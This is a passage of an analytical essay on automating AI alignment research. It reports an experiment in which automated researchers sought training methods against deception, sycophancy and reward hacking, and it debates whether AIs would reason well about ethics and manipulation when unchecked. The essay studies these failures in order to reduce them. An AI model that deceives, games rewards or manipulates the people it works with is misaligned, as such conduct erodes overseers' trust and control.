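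Another reply is that human research has the same weakness, because human reviewers also share assumptions, especially in small fields. If human research would produce an equally overconfident assessment, slowing automation wouldn't fix it, although more time might. Researchers can also run the same AI model thousands of times with different instructions, which they can't do with a human field. For example, they could have it write the case for safety without a suspect assumption and see how much of the case is left. But they still have to think of the assumption first.

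### What automated researchers can do with measurable targets

An experiment published in August 2026 gives some support to the first stage of Carlsmith's plan. As part of a research programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

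For each kind, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, wrote a description of it, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. They could build on each other's results, but couldn't use data from any benchmark or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

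closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closed half the gap. The researchers combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap gives 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

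For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark, they did not produce a method that generalised.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison.

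In a fairer test, some automated researchers started from a human idea and others chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each kind. The two groups did about equally well, so on problems like these, the automated researchers apparently didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin.

Chen and colleagues left out hard-to-supervise tasks, citing the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. They write that a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This is mostly true of the search itself, although language models graded some of the benchmarks. But people still chose the benchmarks. In this experiment, deception means that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. Whether this definition covers the kinds of deception people fear from much more capable systems is a conceptual question that benchmark scores can't settle.

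Researchers could try the same approach on LMCA by having automated researchers search for training methods that improve a model's ratings of critiques. New critiques, rated by philosophers who had no part in the original dataset, could serve as the unseen benchmark. A successful method would make models agree better with expert raters, which is useful, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that both groups of raters make.

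One of the experiment's safeguards would suit conceptual work too. Each automated researcher had to describe its method before seeing the result and couldn't change the description afterwards. A philosopher could have a model write down what would count against a thesis before defending it.

### Capability and disposition in philosophy

Even a reliable way of finding errors wouldn't ensure that a model reasons as people would want when nobody is checking. This is why, in philosophy, Carlsmith worries more about AIs' dispositions than their capabilities. An AI that is better than people at everything will, by definition, be better at working out how people would extend a concept like manipulation to a new case, but it might not act on that knowledge.

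He suggests that the right disposition might be especially hard to produce because human ethical reasoning may depend on peculiarities of human psychology. If it does, an AI may not pick it up from training on science and mathematics. Different alien species would probably develop similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, because some ways work better than others, but they might not develop similar ways of deciding whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments.

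Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to match human philosophy exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the cases that matter, and so could an AI. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that people don't want it to kill them or lie about its motives. He suggests building systems that are safe in these obvious ways and using them to help with the harder questions. Questions about manipulation may need answers sooner, because the systems that help with this research will themselves be in a position to manipulate the people they work with.

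The argument about capability is true by definition of an AI that is better at everything, but it doesn't show that philosophical ability will arrive before dangerous abilities do. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter a lot for earlier systems. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects mainly that AI systems might become better than people at most things while their philosophy remained poor or distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. They might also seem competent at philosophy without having learned all the important parts of it.

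The commenter sees one narrow way out, which is for the AI systems to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that calls for a pause. The commenter expects them to lack this insight by default but thinks it might be easier to teach than philosophy itself.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. Rising conceptual scores make a very large gap less likely, but they don't measure abilities such as noticing a new philosophical problem. For current models, capability still looks like a serious concern, as does disposition.

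The same commenter objects that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much. Developers would have to impose one philosophical tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all, and the commenter finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith's standard of what people would endorse on reflection partly resolves this, because it doesn't require copying their present mistakes. But people from different traditions might still disagree after reflecting, so the objection seems strong for ethics. It seems much weaker for cases like Aunt Dahlia, where careful readers agree.

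Another commenter is concerned about reflective equilibrium, the method of revising principles and intuitions until they fit together. Critics such as Peter Singer argue that some intuitions may be prejudices, and that fitting a theory to them gives no reason to believe it. If developers included this method in their definition of good philosophy, they would build one side of this dispute into their systems. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way.

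A third objection is that people shouldn't let AI systems reach the point of facing Carlsmith's dilemmas about manipulation. This commenter thinks a world in which that happens is already absurdly dangerous. Carlsmith also favours slowing AI development where possible, but doubts that people will manage a long pause.

Researchers could start to separate capability from disposition by comparing what a model predicts with what it does. They might ask one copy of a model whether thoughtful people would call certain fundraising messages manipulative, and check its answers against a panel's. They would then ask another copy to raise as much money as it can without manipulating anyone, and show its messages to the same panel. If the model predicted the panel's judgements well but still wrote messages the panel considered manipulative, the problem would mainly be its disposition. If it predicted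 them poorly, it would lack at least part of the capability. This test only works where people can judge the messages. For the cases that worry Carlsmith most, which are too complicated to explain to anyone, researchers would have to extrapolate from simpler ones.
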